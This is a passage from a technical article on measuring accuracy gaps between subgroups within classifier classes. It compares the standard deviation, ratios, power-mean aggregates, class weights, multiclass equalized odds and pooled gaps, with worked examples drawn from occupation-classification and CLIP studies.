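The standard deviation weights each subgroup's squared distance from the class accuracy by its number of examples. This suits a developer who wants to know how uneven accuracy is across the whole class. But squaring removes the sign, so one weak subgroup among strong ones counts the same as one strong subgroup among weak ones. If model A's accuracies were 95%, 95%, 95% and 60%, its standard deviation would equal model B's.

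The weighting also makes failures on rare subgroups hard to see in the standard deviation. When model A's weakest subgroup shrinks from a quarter of the class to 5%, the standard deviation falls from 14.7 to about 7.5 points, while average minus worst rises from 25.5 to 32.3 and the class gap stays at 35. Even when subgroups are equal in size, a single failure has little effect on the standard deviation if there are many of them. If 99 subgroups have an accuracy of 95% and one has 60%, the standard deviation is only 3.5 points.

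Another option is to rank the subgroups and subtract the average accuracy of the worse half from that of the better half. Because they had as many as 12 subgroups, Dullerud and colleagues compared the top six with the bottom six. This difference is steadier than the gap between the best and worst subgroups, and it shows whether the classifier favours one broad set of subgroups over another. However, it is a poor way to find a single failing subgroup. With eleven subgroups at 95% and one at 60%, the worse half averages 89.2%, so the difference is under 6 points.

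The class gap limits the difference between every pair of subgroups more tightly than any of these alternatives does, so a developer needs it to promise that no kind of example fares much worse than any other. To describe the whole class, the developer should add the standard deviation or, if there are only a few subgroups, list their accuracies.

### Differences and ratios

A ratio compares two subgroups by division instead of subtraction. Near 100% accuracy, the two approaches can give opposite impressions.

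| Subgroup accuracies | Difference | Ratio of accuracies | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% and 99.0% | 0.9 points | 0.99 | 10 |
| 60% and 50% | 10 points | 0.83 | 1.25 |

The first pair has error rates of 0.1% and 1.0%, so the classifier is ten times as likely to be wrong about an example from the worse subgroup. The second pair has error rates of 40% and 50%, a ratio of only 1.25, but the difference between them is about eleven times as large as in the first pair. The ratio of accuracies also shows a larger gap for the second pair, because two accuracies near 100% always have a ratio close to 1.

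The difference shows how many more errors occur in the worse subgroup. Per 1,000 examples in each subgroup, that is 9 more in the first pair and 100 more in the second. The ratio of error rates shows relative risk, which may matter more when errors are rare but serious.

Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2022) argue in *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification* that when some labels are very rare, differences are close to zero for every reasonable classifier, while ratios have no upper limit and can become meaninglessly high. They cite an earlier warning by Calmon and colleagues against using ratios when one of the rates is very small.

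The objection to differences applies to only some class gaps. In screening for a rare disease, recall for the class "diseased" uses only people who have the disease, so the disease's rarity doesn't push the class gap towards zero. The objection does apply to the class "healthy", because a usable test must be right about nearly all healthy people, so every subgroup's accuracy is near 100% and the gap is small. If two subgroups have accuracies of 99.9% and 99.0%, the class gap is only 0.9 points, but the test gives 1,000 false alarms per million healthy people in the first subgroup and 10,000 per million in the second.

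The ratio of error rates is undefined if the classifier makes no mistakes in the best subgroup, and unstable if it makes only a few. An error rate of 0.1% on 1,000 test examples is a single mistake, and a second would cut the ratio in the first pair from 10 to 5. The simplest solution is to report the best and worst accuracies along with the class gap, so that readers can calculate either comparison.

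### Two meanings of "Gap"

In many papers, the column headed "Gap" reports something other than the best subgroup's score minus the worst's. In *SegDebias*, Wu and Cai (2025) define it as average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, and describe their metrics as common in studies of group robustness. Bissoto and colleagues (2025), however, use "performance gap" for best minus worst.

When two groups are the same size, their average lies halfway between them, so the average minus the worst is half of the best minus the worst. In the COCO-GB results, the first version of CLIP has an average of 86.2% and a gap of 6 points by the definition in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (best minus worst). The gap would be 3 points by Wu and Cai's definition (average minus worst). A reader who compared the two papers without checking the definitions could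 mistake the smaller gap for a real improvement.

With more than two subgroups, the definitions can rank models differently. Suppose model C has accuracies of 90%, 90%, 90% and 60% on four equal subgroups of a class, and model D has 98%, 70%, 66% and 62%.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | 82.5% | 74% |
| Best minus worst | 30 points | 36 points |
| Average minus worst | 22.5 points | 12 points |

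Model C has a smaller gap than model D if the gap is best minus worst, but a larger one if it is average minus worst. Model D does better on the second measure mainly because its two middle subgroups are nearly as weak as its worst one.

Average minus worst can mislead when it is reported alone, as Wu and Cai's results show. On Waterbirds, the Contrastive Adapters method averaged 96.2% and scored 86.9% in the worst group, a gap of 9.3 points. FairerCLIP, another method, averaged 85.1% and scored 78.1% in the worst group, with a reported gap of 7.1 points. FairerCLIP has the smaller gap, but Contrastive Adapters scored about 9 points higher in the worst group and 11 points higher on average.

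With one version of CLIP, Wu and Cai's method reduced the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 27.6 to 10.9 points. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.7 points and average accuracy fell by 8.0, so nearly half of the reduction came from a lower average. The gap between the best and worst subgroups can also shrink because accuracy in the best subgroup falls.

The groups in that study also come from both classes, so the measure can mix differences between classes with differences within them. Suppose accuracy is 95% for one class and 60% for the other, regardless of background. If the groups are equal in size, average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy is 17.5 points, even though the gap within each class is zero.

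In a third meaning, the gap is the difference between a subgroup's performance and that of all the examples outside it. Bissoto and colleagues report a largest accuracy gap of 26 points by this measure in their 2026 study of enlarged hearts. The difference between the best and worst of the same subgroups is 31 points.

### What recall leaves out

Within one class, a subgroup's accuracy is its recall for that class, so the subgroup's mix of classes cannot affect the gap. In the enlarged-heart study, sensitivity was 12 points higher on X-rays taken from back to front than on the other images, but overall accuracy was only 3 points higher, because most of the images show normal hearts.

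Recall doesn't measure how often a label is correct once the classifier has given it. Suppose a test finds 90% of the diseased people in each of two groups and gives false alarms to 5% of the healthy people in each. Recall for each class is the same in both groups, so every class gap is zero. But if half of the first group and a tenth of the second have the disease, about 95% of positive results are correct in the first group and only 67% in the second. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) describe equal error rates as the viewpoint of the person being judged, and equal reliability as that of the decision maker. They prove that an imperfect classifier generally can't provide both if the proportions of the classes differ between groups.

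Recall also treats all wrong labels alike. Take a hospital system that classifies patients as emergency, urgent or routine, an example that Grazioso and colleagues use. Suppose it gives true emergencies in two subgroups these labels:

| Label given to true emergencies | Subgroup 1 | Subgroup 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 80% | 80% |
| Urgent | 18% | 2% |
| Routine | 2% | 18% |

The class gap is zero because recall is 80% in both subgroups. But out of every 1,000 emergencies in each subgroup, the system sends 20 to the routine queue in the first and 180 in the second. Subgroups with equal recall cannot differ in this way when there are only two labels, because every error in a class then receives the same wrong label.

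### Multiclass equalized odds

A stricter criterion compares the wrong labels as well. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds, which for a classifier with two labels requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in every group. Sabato and colleagues extend it to any number of labels using the confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each label the classifier can give. Let q(c,k,g) be the share of examples in the cell for class c and subgroup g that receive label k. Multiclass equalized odds holds if, for every class c and every label k,

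q(c,k,g) is the same for all subgroups g.

The whole confusion matrix must therefore be identical in every subgroup. The diagonal entries, where k = c, are the subgroup accuracies s(c,g), so comparing only the diagonal checks whether every class gap is zero. Sabato and colleagues consider this weaker criterion but prefer the full one, because the effect on a misdiagnosed patient may depend on which wrong diagnosis they receive. Comparing the full matrix requires subgroups that appear in every class, such as age groups. For subgroups that belong to one class, such as dog breeds, a developer can compare only the row for that class.

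Grazioso and colleagues call the weaker criterion Diagonal Equality. They complain that the literature uses several other names for it or for its equivalent in error rates, including "multi-class Equal Opportunity" and "Max Loss Discrepancy". Their Off-diagonal Equality requires each wrong label to be equally common in every subgroup. In one of their examples, a credit system wrongly rejects 15% of one group's middle-risk applicants and 45% of another's. If the system also classified half of each group's middle-risk applicants correctly, the class gap would be zero, even though it would wrongly promote 35% of those in the first group and only 5% of those in the second.

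The two criteria are not symmetrical. Every row of a confusion matrix adds up to 100%, so

s(c,g) = 1 − Σ_{k≠c} q(c,k,g)

If every wrong label is equally common in all subgroups, the sum on the right is the same for all of them, and so is the recall. Grazioso and colleagues use this argument to prove that Off-diagonal Equality is equivalent to full equalized odds. But subgroups with equal recall have only the same total share of wrong labels, and can still differ in how often each wrong label occurs, as in the emergency example.

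This proof requires exact equality, which real classifiers rarely achieve. When the rates of each wrong label are only approximately equal across subgroups, small differences can add up to a large difference in recall. With 100 classes, each example has 99 possible wrong labels. If each is 0.3 percentage points more common in one subgroup than in another, recall differs by 29.7 points. A developer should therefore measure the class gap even when every wrong label looks nearly balanced.

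There are several ways to measure a violation of equalized odds. Grazioso and colleagues take the largest difference between any two groups in any entry of the matrix. For the emergencies, this difference is 16 points, and it occurs for both the "urgent" and "routine" labels.

Sabato and colleagues instead estimate the share of people whom the classifier treats differently from a common baseline, choosing the baseline that makes this share as small as possible. In the emergency example, each subgroup has at least 80% of its patients labelled emergency, 2% labelled urgent and 2% labelled routine. The two subgroups therefore have 84% of their results in common, and if they are equal in size, the measure is the remaining 16%. This measure has the advantage of a concrete meaning and the same scale as the error rate.

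The measure can also treat some labels as equivalent. A developer who thinks all wrong labels do equal harm can merge them, and the result for the emergencies drops to zero, matching the class gap. Sabato and colleagues give the example of predicting votes, where confusing two similar parties might not matter. They show that merging labels never raises the measured unfairness.

Merging classes for convenience can hide a disparity that matters. Grazioso and colleagues trained a classifier on census records to sort people into three classes by income and education. The largest difference between men and women in any entry of the confusion matrix was 33 points. They then compared each class with the other two combined, a common way to apply two-label measures. The largest difference was now 9 points for the class with a low income and less education, 18 points for the high-income class, and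 still 33 points for the class with a low income and more education. An auditor wouldn't know in advance to choose that last class.

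## Averaging the gaps or taking the worst class

A classifier with C classes has C class gaps. To compare two classifiers, or to follow one through training, a developer usually wants a single number, the aggregate gap. The common choices are the mean of the class gaps, their root mean square and their maximum. All three belong to one family, the power means:

M_p = [ (1/C) × Σ_c Δ(c)^p ]^(1/p)

The formula raises each class gap to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. This gives the ordinary mean when p = 1 and the root mean square when p = 2. As p grows, the largest gap makes up a growing share of the sum, so M_p approaches the maximum, which is by convention the case p = ∞.

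Suppose model A has a gap of 10 points in each of ten classes, while model B has a gap of 4 points in nine classes and 46 points in one. Every power mean of model A's gaps is 10. For model B, the mean is (9 × 4 + 46) / 10 = 8.2, and the root mean square is √[(9 × 16 + 2,116) / 10] = 15.0.

| Exponent p | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | 10 | 8.2 |
| 1.3 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 2 (root mean square) | 10 | 15.0 |
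| 3 | 10 | 21.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 36.5 |
| ∞ (maximum) | 10 | 46 |

Model B has a smaller aggregate gap than model A when the exponent p is below about 1.3, and a larger one when p is above it. Both rankings are correct, because model B has smaller subgroup gaps in nine classes and a much larger gap in the tenth, and p sets how heavily the tenth class counts.

A power mean never falls as p rises. For any classifier, the mean is therefore no larger than the root mean square, which is no larger than the maximum, and the three are equal only if every class has the same gap. All three are in percentage points, so readers can easily compare one paper's mean with another's root mean square by mistake, which tends to make the paper that reports the mean look better.

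### Mean, root mean square and maximum

The mean is the expected gap of a class picked at random, so it describes typical behaviour. With ten classes, narrowing the gap in any one of them by one point lowers the mean by 0.1 points. The mean suits a developer who has many classes and wants to know whether a change to the model helps in most of them. It also changes little when the test set gives a poor estimate of one class's gap.

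The mean can hide a large gap in one class, just as overall accuracy can hide poor performance on one subgroup. With C classes, the largest gap can be up to C times the mean. A mean of 8.2 points over ten classes could come from nine classes with no gap and one with a gap of 82 points. With 100 classes, a mean of 1 point is compatible with a gap of 100 points in one of them.

Squaring gives large gaps more influence. If model B's gap of 46 points falls to 45, its root mean square falls by about 0.3 points. If one of its 4-point gaps falls to 3, the root mean square falls by about 0.02. There is also an exact relation between the root mean square and the mean:

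(root mean square)² = (mean)² + (standard deviation of the class gaps)²

For model B, 15.0² ≈ 8.2² + 12.6². The root mean square is therefore high when the gaps are large on average, vary a lot between classes, or both. It also gives a tighter upper limit on the largest gap than the mean does, because no class gap can exceed √C times the root mean square. For model B that limit is 47.5 points, close to the actual largest gap of 46.

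However, the root mean square is hard to interpret. Model B's value is 15.0, but none of its classes has a gap close to 15 points. A model with a gap of 15 points in every class would have the same value, but a developer would need to repair it quite differently.

Only the maximum gives a direct upper limit on the gap in every class. Model A's maximum is 10 points, so no two subgroups of the same class differ by more than 10 points on the test set. A developer who cannot accept a serious failure in any class needs the maximum.

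The maximum, however, depends on a single class. It would stay the same if model B's nine small gaps all grew from 4 points to 46, or if they all shrank to zero. Errors in small test samples also distort the maximum more than the other options, and the distortion grows with the number of classes.

### Averages over the worst classes

A compromise is to average only the 10% or 20% of classes with the largest gaps. Li and colleagues' measure for subpopulations, conditional value-at-risk, applies the same calculation to people instead of classes. For model B, the worst 10% is a single class, so the result is the maximum, 46 points. The worst 20% is two classes, with an average gap of 25 points. Models A and B tie at 10 points when the average covers the worst seven classes, and model B has the smaller average gap only when more classes are included.

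The method is more useful when there are many classes. With 100 classes, the worst 20% includes 20 of them, so a 10-point error in one class's gap changes the average by about half a point. But averaging can also dilute an isolated failure. If 99 classes have a gap of 4 points and one has a gap of 46, the average is only 6.1 points over the worst 20% and 8.2 over the worst 10%.

*Embracing Diversity* (Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues, 2024) reported averages of this kind for zero-shot classifiers, which label an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes and need no training on the task. Their accuracy can vary widely within a class. CLIP, for example, recognised 97.3% of typical pears but 45.2% of peeled pears and 30.3% of puréed ones, a gap of 67 percentage points between the best and worst subgroups.

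As a remedy, the researchers described each class in many ways instead of one. A language model lists possible attributes, such as "sliced" or "in a bowl", and the classifier scores each class by the 16 descriptions that best match the image. They compared this with the standard zero-shot method and with CHiLS, an earlier method that adds the names of finer subclasses. The table gives average accuracies over four datasets from the Breeds collection, whose finer labels serve as the true subgroups.

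| Method | All images | Worst subgroup of each class, averaged | Worst 20% of classes | Worst 20% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.2% | 48.4% | 50.7% | 35.9% |
| CHiLS | 79.4% | 52.7% | 51.8% | 38.4% |
| Moayeri and colleagues | 79.5% | 51.2% | 52.6% | 38.6% |

CHiLS is 1.4 points better on the average of each class's worst subgroup, while the new method is 0.8 points better on the worst 20% of classes. On the worst 20% of cells, the two are practically equal. These columns can rank the methods differently because the average of worst subgroups includes one subgroup from every class, even classes that are easy for the model, while the worst 20% of cells may come mostly from a few hard classes.

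The exact percentage may matter less than looking at the worst classes at all. Moayeri and colleagues varied the number of descriptions that count towards a class's score, and found the same trade-off between overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst classes at 5%, 10% and 20%.

All these figures are accuracies, and ranking classes by gap instead can pick out quite different classes. On a dataset of aircraft models, the standard method and three existing alternatives all scored 0% on the worst 20% of classes, although their overall accuracies were 31% to 34%. A class that the classifier always gets wrong has a gap of zero, so a ranking by gap would place it among the most even. A developer should therefore check the classes with the lowest accuracy separately.

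### Occupation classification

Research on predicting occupations shows how much the choice of summary matters, because several groups have combined gaps on the same dataset in different ways. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the opening sentence, which states the person's occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They inferred gender from the pronouns in each biography, using two categories.

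For each occupation, they subtracted the recall for men from the recall for women. With only two subgroups, the class gap is the absolute value of this difference. Their simplest classifier, based only on which words appear in a biography, recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, so the signed difference is −16.5 points and the class gap is 16.5 points.

De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correlation between the signed difference and the share of women in each occupation, instead of averaging the 28 differences. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. The correlation was between 0.82 and 0.86 for their three types of classifier. The classifiers tended to recognise women less often than men in occupations with few women, and men less often than women in occupations with few men.

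The sign of the gap matters here because such a classifier can make an existing imbalance worse. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set but 11.6% of the surgeons whom the classifier recognised. If a recruiter considered only those surgeons, and another classifier later screened the ones hired, the share of women would fall again. An aggregate of unsigned gaps hides this pattern because it counts a gap that favours the minority the same as one that harms it.

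A correlation does not depend on the overall size of the gaps. Suppose women make up 80%, 50% and 20% of the workforce in three occupations. The correlation between these shares and the signed differences is exactly 1 whether the differences are +1, 0 and −1 points or +30, 0 and −30 points.

Later that year, many of the same researchers switched to measuring the size of the gaps. In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) reported the root mean square of the occupation gaps because they cared more about reducing large biases than small ones. They also reported the maximum gap to analyze the worst case. Besides the biographies, they used Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

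They wanted to shrink the gaps without using gender or race labels in training. Names carry information about both, so they discouraged the classifier from linking a person's name to the probability it gives to that person's true occupation. One version, CluCL, sorts names into clusters and penalises differences between the clusters. The other, CoCL, directly penalises the covariance between the name and the probability. The table shows the gender gaps in percentage points, with each method at the stronger of two penalty settings.

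| Data and training | Mean recall over classes | Root mean square | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 79.5% | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| Adult, CoCL | 79.0% | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Biographies, ordinary | 78.8% | 17.3 | 51.1 |
| Biographies, CluCL | 78.1% | 16.5 | 48.6 |
| Biographies, CoCL | 77.9% | 16.9 | 51.2 |
| Biographies without names and pronouns, ordinary | 78.5% | 11.1 | 38.5 |
| Biographies without names and pronouns, CoCL | 77.5% | 10.8 | 38.7 |

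With ordinary training, the classifier for Adult is more uneven than the one for biographies by the root mean square, 29.9 points to 17.3. By the maximum it is less uneven, 30.3 points to 51.1. Adult resembles model A. It has only two classes, and the two figures imply that their gaps are almost the same, about 30.3 and 29.5 points. The biographies are more like model B. The occupation with the largest gap contributes roughly 31% of the sum of squares, and the other 27 occupations have a root mean square of about 14.6 points. (These are estimates, since the published figures are averages over four runs.)

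The disagreement also depends on the number of classes. With two classes, the root mean square is at least 71% of the maximum, but with 28 it can be as low as 19%. It is therefore risky to compare root mean squares between tasks with very different numbers of classes, even when the formula is the same.

The summaries also move in opposite directions under CoCL. On the biographies, it lowered the root mean square by 0.4 points and raised the maximum by 0.1. After the researchers deleted names and pronouns, it lowered the root mean square by 0.3 points and raised the maximum by 0.2. These differences are small and averaged over four runs with no measure of spread, so they are no evidence that CoCL helps or harms.

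Deleting the names and pronouns reduced the gaps much more than either training method did. It cut their root mean square by about a third and their maximum by a quarter, while mean recall fell by only 0.3 points. When De-Arteaga and colleagues made the same deletion with a similar classifier, the gaps shrank, but their correlation with the share of women in each occupation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

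The root mean square is still used. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Fair Learning* that their training method lowered it from 15.6 to 9.0 points on the biographies, while accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. Cheng, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) used it in *Social Norm Bias* for the same reason as Romanov and colleagues, but also showed what it can miss. They set separate decision thresholds for men and women, which reduced the root mean square to zero.

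They then looked only at women and measured how closely each biography resembled a typical biography of a woman. In occupations with few women, the classifier tended to give higher scores to women whose biographies read more like men's. Across occupations, the strength of this preference correlated with the gender balance at up to 0.85. Changing the thresholds could not reduce the preference, because moving a threshold doesn't change the order of the women's scores. Since this disparity is among women, no method of combining the gaps between men and women would reveal it.

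Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, reported both sums and correlations. Adding up the gaps gives the same ranking as the mean when the number of classes is fixed, but a sum grows with the number of classes. Their classifier's recall gaps came to 2.35 over 28 occupations, or 8.4 points per occupation. That figure looks much better than the 15.6 points that Shi and colleagues give for ordinary training, but it is a mean and theirs is a root mean square. (The printed formula for the sum also lacks absolute-value signs, without which gaps in opposite directions would cancel. The accompanying description of the sum as a measure of absolute bias suggests that the calculation included them.)

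Orgad and Belinkov ran the experiment mainly to see how the make-up of the test set affects such summaries. They tested one classifier on the original biographies and on two versions with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, one made by repeating biographies and the other by discarding them. They measured precision (the share of people given an occupation label who have that occupation) as well as recall.

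| Summary | Original | Balanced by repeating | Balanced by discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of recall gaps | 2.35 | 2.41 | 2.38 |
| Correlation of recall gap with share of women | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sum of precision gaps | 1.87 | 2.59 | 3.69 |
| Correlation of precision gap with share of women | 0.71 | −0.80 | −0.89 |

The summaries of recall hardly changed, because recall for female nurses does not depend on how many male nurses are in the test set, but the summaries of precision changed completely. In the original data, 91% of nurses are women, so a woman the classifier labels a nurse usually is one. In the balanced data, the classifier still labels too many women as nurses, and more of those labels are wrong. Class gaps are computed from recall, so an aggregate of them is much less sensitive to the test set's gender balance than one built from precision.

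### Class weights

The mean and the root mean square, as defined so far, give every class the same weight. A more general formula lets the weights differ:

M_p = [ Σ_c w(c) × Δ(c)^p ]^(1/p)

where the weights w(c) are positive and add up to 1. Equal weighting sets each w(c) to 1/C.

Weights can reverse a ranking just as the exponent can. If model B's worst class has weight w and the other nine classes share the rest, model B's mean gap is 4 + 42w points, which exceeds model A's 10 points when w is more than one seventh, or about 14%. Its root mean square exceeds 10 points when w is more than 4%. With equal weights, w is 10%, so model B has a smaller mean than model A but a larger root mean square. The weights don't affect the maximum, which is 46 points for model B.

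One option is to weight each class by its share of the test examples. The mean is then the expected class gap for an example picked at random, which is useful if the classes are as common in practice as in the test set. But rare classes again have little effect on the result. The biographies include 118,400 of professors and 1,406 of rappers, so professors would have 84 times the weight. A gap of 50 points for rappers would add less than 0.2 points to the weighted mean, compared with 1.8 points under equal weights. The class frequencies may also reflect how the researchers collected the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people with online biographies differ from the workforce as a whole.

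Equal weights keep common classes from hiding gaps in rare ones, but they also give full weight to gaps that the test set measures imprecisely. De-Arteaga and colleagues kept a quarter of the biographies for testing, including those of about 350 rappers. Just under 10% of the rappers in the dataset are women, so the recall for female rappers is computed from about 34 people, and changing one prediction moves it by about 3 percentage points.

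Shi and colleagues face a similar choice in their training method, which penalises the model for keeping information about the sensitive attribute within each class. They weight classes in proportion to the fourth power of their frequency, because they estimate the penalty from sets of four examples. With the class sizes in the biographies, these weights would count professors about 50 million times as heavily as rappers. The researchers acknowledge that this protects rare classes only weakly. But equal weights make one of the constants in their theoretical guarantee very large whenever any class is rare. They conclude that the choice should depend on which classes the developer wants to protect.

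A developer can also weight classes by the harm that errors cause. If mistakes in model B's worst class are five times as harmful as mistakes in any other, giving that class five times the weight raises the mean from 8.2 to (9 × 4 + 5 × 46) / 14 = 19 points. For the maximum, the developer has to multiply each gap by the harm of an error in that class before taking the largest, because weights inside the power mean no longer matter when p is infinite. The result then measures harm and no longer guarantees a limit on the gaps in percentage points.

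Weighting classes by how much their gaps matter is only as good as the judgement behind the weights, but equal weights also rest on a judgement, that a gap matters equally in every class. Orgad and Belinkov give the example of a program that filters job applications. A developer might worry more about a gap in how often suitable men and women pass the filter than about a gap among unsuitable applicants, because the first means that qualified people of one gender are rejected more often.

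### The equalized odds difference

The job application filter has only two classes, "suitable" and "unsuitable". A widely available measure for two-class classifiers is the equalized odds difference, which is calculated from two rates in each subgroup. The true positive rate is the share of suitable applicants who pass, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants who pass.

The true positive rate is the recall of the positive class. The false positive rate is 1 minus the recall of the negative class, because an unsuitable applicant who does not pass has received the correct label. Write s(0,g) for the recall of the negative class in subgroup g, and Δ(0) for the gap of that class. Then

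max_g [1 − s(0,g)] − min_g [1 − s(0,g)] = max_g s(0,g) − min_g s(0,g) = Δ(0)

The gap in false positive rates therefore equals the class gap of the negative class, and the equalized odds difference combines two class gaps.

Fairlearn, a Python package for measuring and reducing unfairness, offers two ways to combine the two class gaps. The default, "worst_case", returns the larger gap, which is the power mean with p = ∞. The other, "mean", returns the average of the two, which is the power mean with p = 1 and equal weights. Both descriptions assume the package's default setting, which compares the subgroups with one another. Another setting compares each subgroup with the overall rate and does not give class gaps. With two labels, "worst_case" also matches Grazioso and colleagues' measure, the largest difference between groups in any entry of the confusion matrix.

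Suppose a filter passes 90% of suitable men and 70% of suitable women, along with 5% of unsuitable men and 8% of unsuitable women. The class gaps are 20 and 3 points, so "worst_case" gives 20 and "mean" gives 11.5. A second filter with gaps of 14 points in both classes would score 14 under either option. It looks better than the first filter under "worst_case" but worse under "mean".

With two classes, the mean is never less than half of the maximum, so a large gap can't disappear in the average as it can with 100 classes. But in screening for a rare disease, where the gap for the healthy class is usually close to zero, the "mean" option returns about half of the gap for people with the disease. Two studies of the same test could then mislead readers by reporting equalized odds differences of 10 and 20 points only because they used different options.

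The average and the worst-class gap are each zero only if both class gaps are zero, and the classifier then satisfies equalized odds exactly on the test set. Shi and colleagues point out that the same is true of the root mean square when there are two classes. With three or more classes, subgroups with equal recall can still receive different wrong labels, so zero gaps don't guarantee equalized odds.

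## Whether to combine the classes before or after taking the gap

The aggregates described so far all take a gap within each class and then combine the classes. A developer can instead combine each subgroup's examples from all classes, calculate one accuracy per subgroup, and subtract the lowest from the highest to get the pooled gap. The pooled gap is easy to calculate, and each accuracy uses more examples, but it can be much larger or smaller than an average of class gaps.

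### A pooled gap when every class gap is zero

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats and dogs. It recognises 95% of cats and 65% of dogs, both indoors and outdoors, so both class gaps are zero. But the class mix differs between the subgroups. Cats make up 80% of the indoor photographs and 20% of the outdoor ones. The pooled accuracies are

indoors: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 65% = 89%

outdoors: 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 65% = 71%

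The pooled gap is 18 points. To see where it comes from, let π(g) be the share of cats in subgroup g, and let s(cat) and s(dog) be the two recalls, which are the same in both subgroups. The pooled accuracy of subgroup g is then

A(g) = π(g) × s(cat) + [1 − π(g)] × s(dog) = s(dog) + π(g) × [s(cat) − s(dog)]

Subtracting one subgroup from the other removes the first term:

A(indoors) − A(outdoors) = [π(indoors) − π(outdoors)] × [s(cat) − s(dog)] = 0.6 × 30 points = 18 points

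If each class has the same recall in both subgroups, the pooled gap is the difference in class mix multiplied by the difference in recall between the classes. It is zero if the subgroups have the same class mix or the classes have the same recall.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) derives the same formula in terms of error rates, and its experiments show the problem in real data. In the Adult income data, 31% of men but only 11% of women earn more than $50,000 a year. Three of the training methods tested made the gaps in true and false positive rates small, but two of them still left the error rates for men and women about 12 percentage points apart. The third gave errors in both income classes equal weight in training, which brings the false positive and false negative rates closer together. This almost completely closed the gap in error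 rates between men and women, but the total error rose.

The pooled gap in the example is real, because the classifier mislabels outdoor photographs more often than indoor ones. But it is equally accurate on outdoor and indoor dogs. The problem is that it is poor at recognising dogs, and work on outdoor photographs in particular would not address that.

### Class gaps when the pooled gap is zero

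Now suppose that cats and dogs are equally common in both subgroups, and that the classifier has these recalls:

| | Indoors | Outdoors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Dogs | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Both classes pooled | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

The classifier predicts "cat" more often indoors and "dog" more often outdoors, as it would if it had learned to use the background as a clue. Both class gaps are 20 points, but the pooled gap is zero because the differences have opposite signs. Balancing the test set would not change this, since the class mix is already the same in both subgroups.

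A single formula covers both examples. For any two subgroups a and b, let π(c,g) be the share of subgroup g's examples that belong to class c, and let a bar mark the average over the two subgroups. Then

A(a) − A(b) = Σ_c π̄(c) × [s(c,a) − s(c,b)] + Σ_c s̄(c) × [π(c,a) − π(c,b)]

The first sum contains the differences in recall, which can cancel across classes. The second contains the differences in class mix, which can create a gap on their own. The two sums are 0 and 18 points in the first example, and both are 0 in the second. The two sums can also offset each other, so the pooled gap can be small even when the subgroups differ greatly in both recall and class mix.

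*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) similarly splits the demographic parity difference, another pooled measure, which compares how often two groups receive the positive label, whatever their true class. The parts are a difference in true positive rates, a difference in false positive rates, and the effect of unequal shares of positive cases. Because of this last effect, a usable medical test will give more positive results in a group with more disease, even if it works equally well in both groups.

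### From the gap of averages to the range over all cells

The effect of class mix is easy to remove. Instead of pooling the examples, a developer can average the class recalls within each subgroup, giving every class the same weight:

S(g) = (1/C) × Σ_c s(c,g)

The highest S(g) minus the lowest is the gap of class-averaged accuracies. It is zero in the first example, as it should be, but also zero in the second, because averaging still lets opposite differences cancel. If the subgroups are shared across classes and no cell is empty, this gap is the smallest of five measures that always fall in the same order:

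gap of class-averaged accuracies ≤ mean class gap ≤ root mean square of the class gaps ≤ largest class gap ≤ range over all cells

The last measure is the highest subgroup accuracy in any class minus the lowest in any class.

To prove the first inequality, let a be the subgroup with the highest class-averaged accuracy and b the one with the lowest. Then

S(a) − S(b) = (1/C) × Σ_c [s(c,a) − s(c,b)] ≤ (1/C) × Σ_c Δ(c)

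because no two subgroups of class c can differ by more than Δ(c). The second and third inequalities hold because a power mean never falls as its exponent rises. The last one holds because the two cells that produce the largest class gap are among the cells that the range covers.

Here is an example with three classes:

| | Indoors | Outdoors | Class gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
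| Dogs | 80% | 84% | 4 points |
| Rabbits | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Average | 81.7% | 69.7% | 14.7 points |

The five measures are 12, 14.7, 18.4, 30 and 55 points.

The range of 55 points compares indoor cats with outdoor rabbits, so it mixes the effect of the background with the greater difficulty of classifying rabbits. The largest class gap compares backgrounds only within a class, which gives 30 points for rabbits. Neither the root mean square nor the mean gives the gap of any single class, and the mean also doesn't show how uneven the gaps are. Averaging the accuracies first loses the direction of each gap as well. The classifier does better outdoors on dogs, so their 4 points are subtracted from the other two gaps instead of added, which gives (10 − 4 + 30) / 3 = 12.

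With more than two subgroups, the loss from averaging first can be much greater. For example, suppose there are three classes and three backgrounds, and each class scores 60% on a different background and 90% on the other two. Every background then averages 80%, so the gap between the averages is zero, even though the gap within each class is 30 points.

The ordering of the measures is useful when a paper reports only one of them. If the gap of class-averaged accuracies is 12 points, at least one class must have a gap of 12 points or more. If the range over all cells is 5 points, none of the other four measures can exceed 5 points.

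The pooled gap has no fixed place in the order. It cannot exceed the range over all cells, because each pooled accuracy is an average of cells. In the first example it is 18 points, larger than every measure except the range, which is 30. The pooled gap is guaranteed to be no larger than the mean class gap only if the subgroups have the same class mix and the mean is weighted by that mix.

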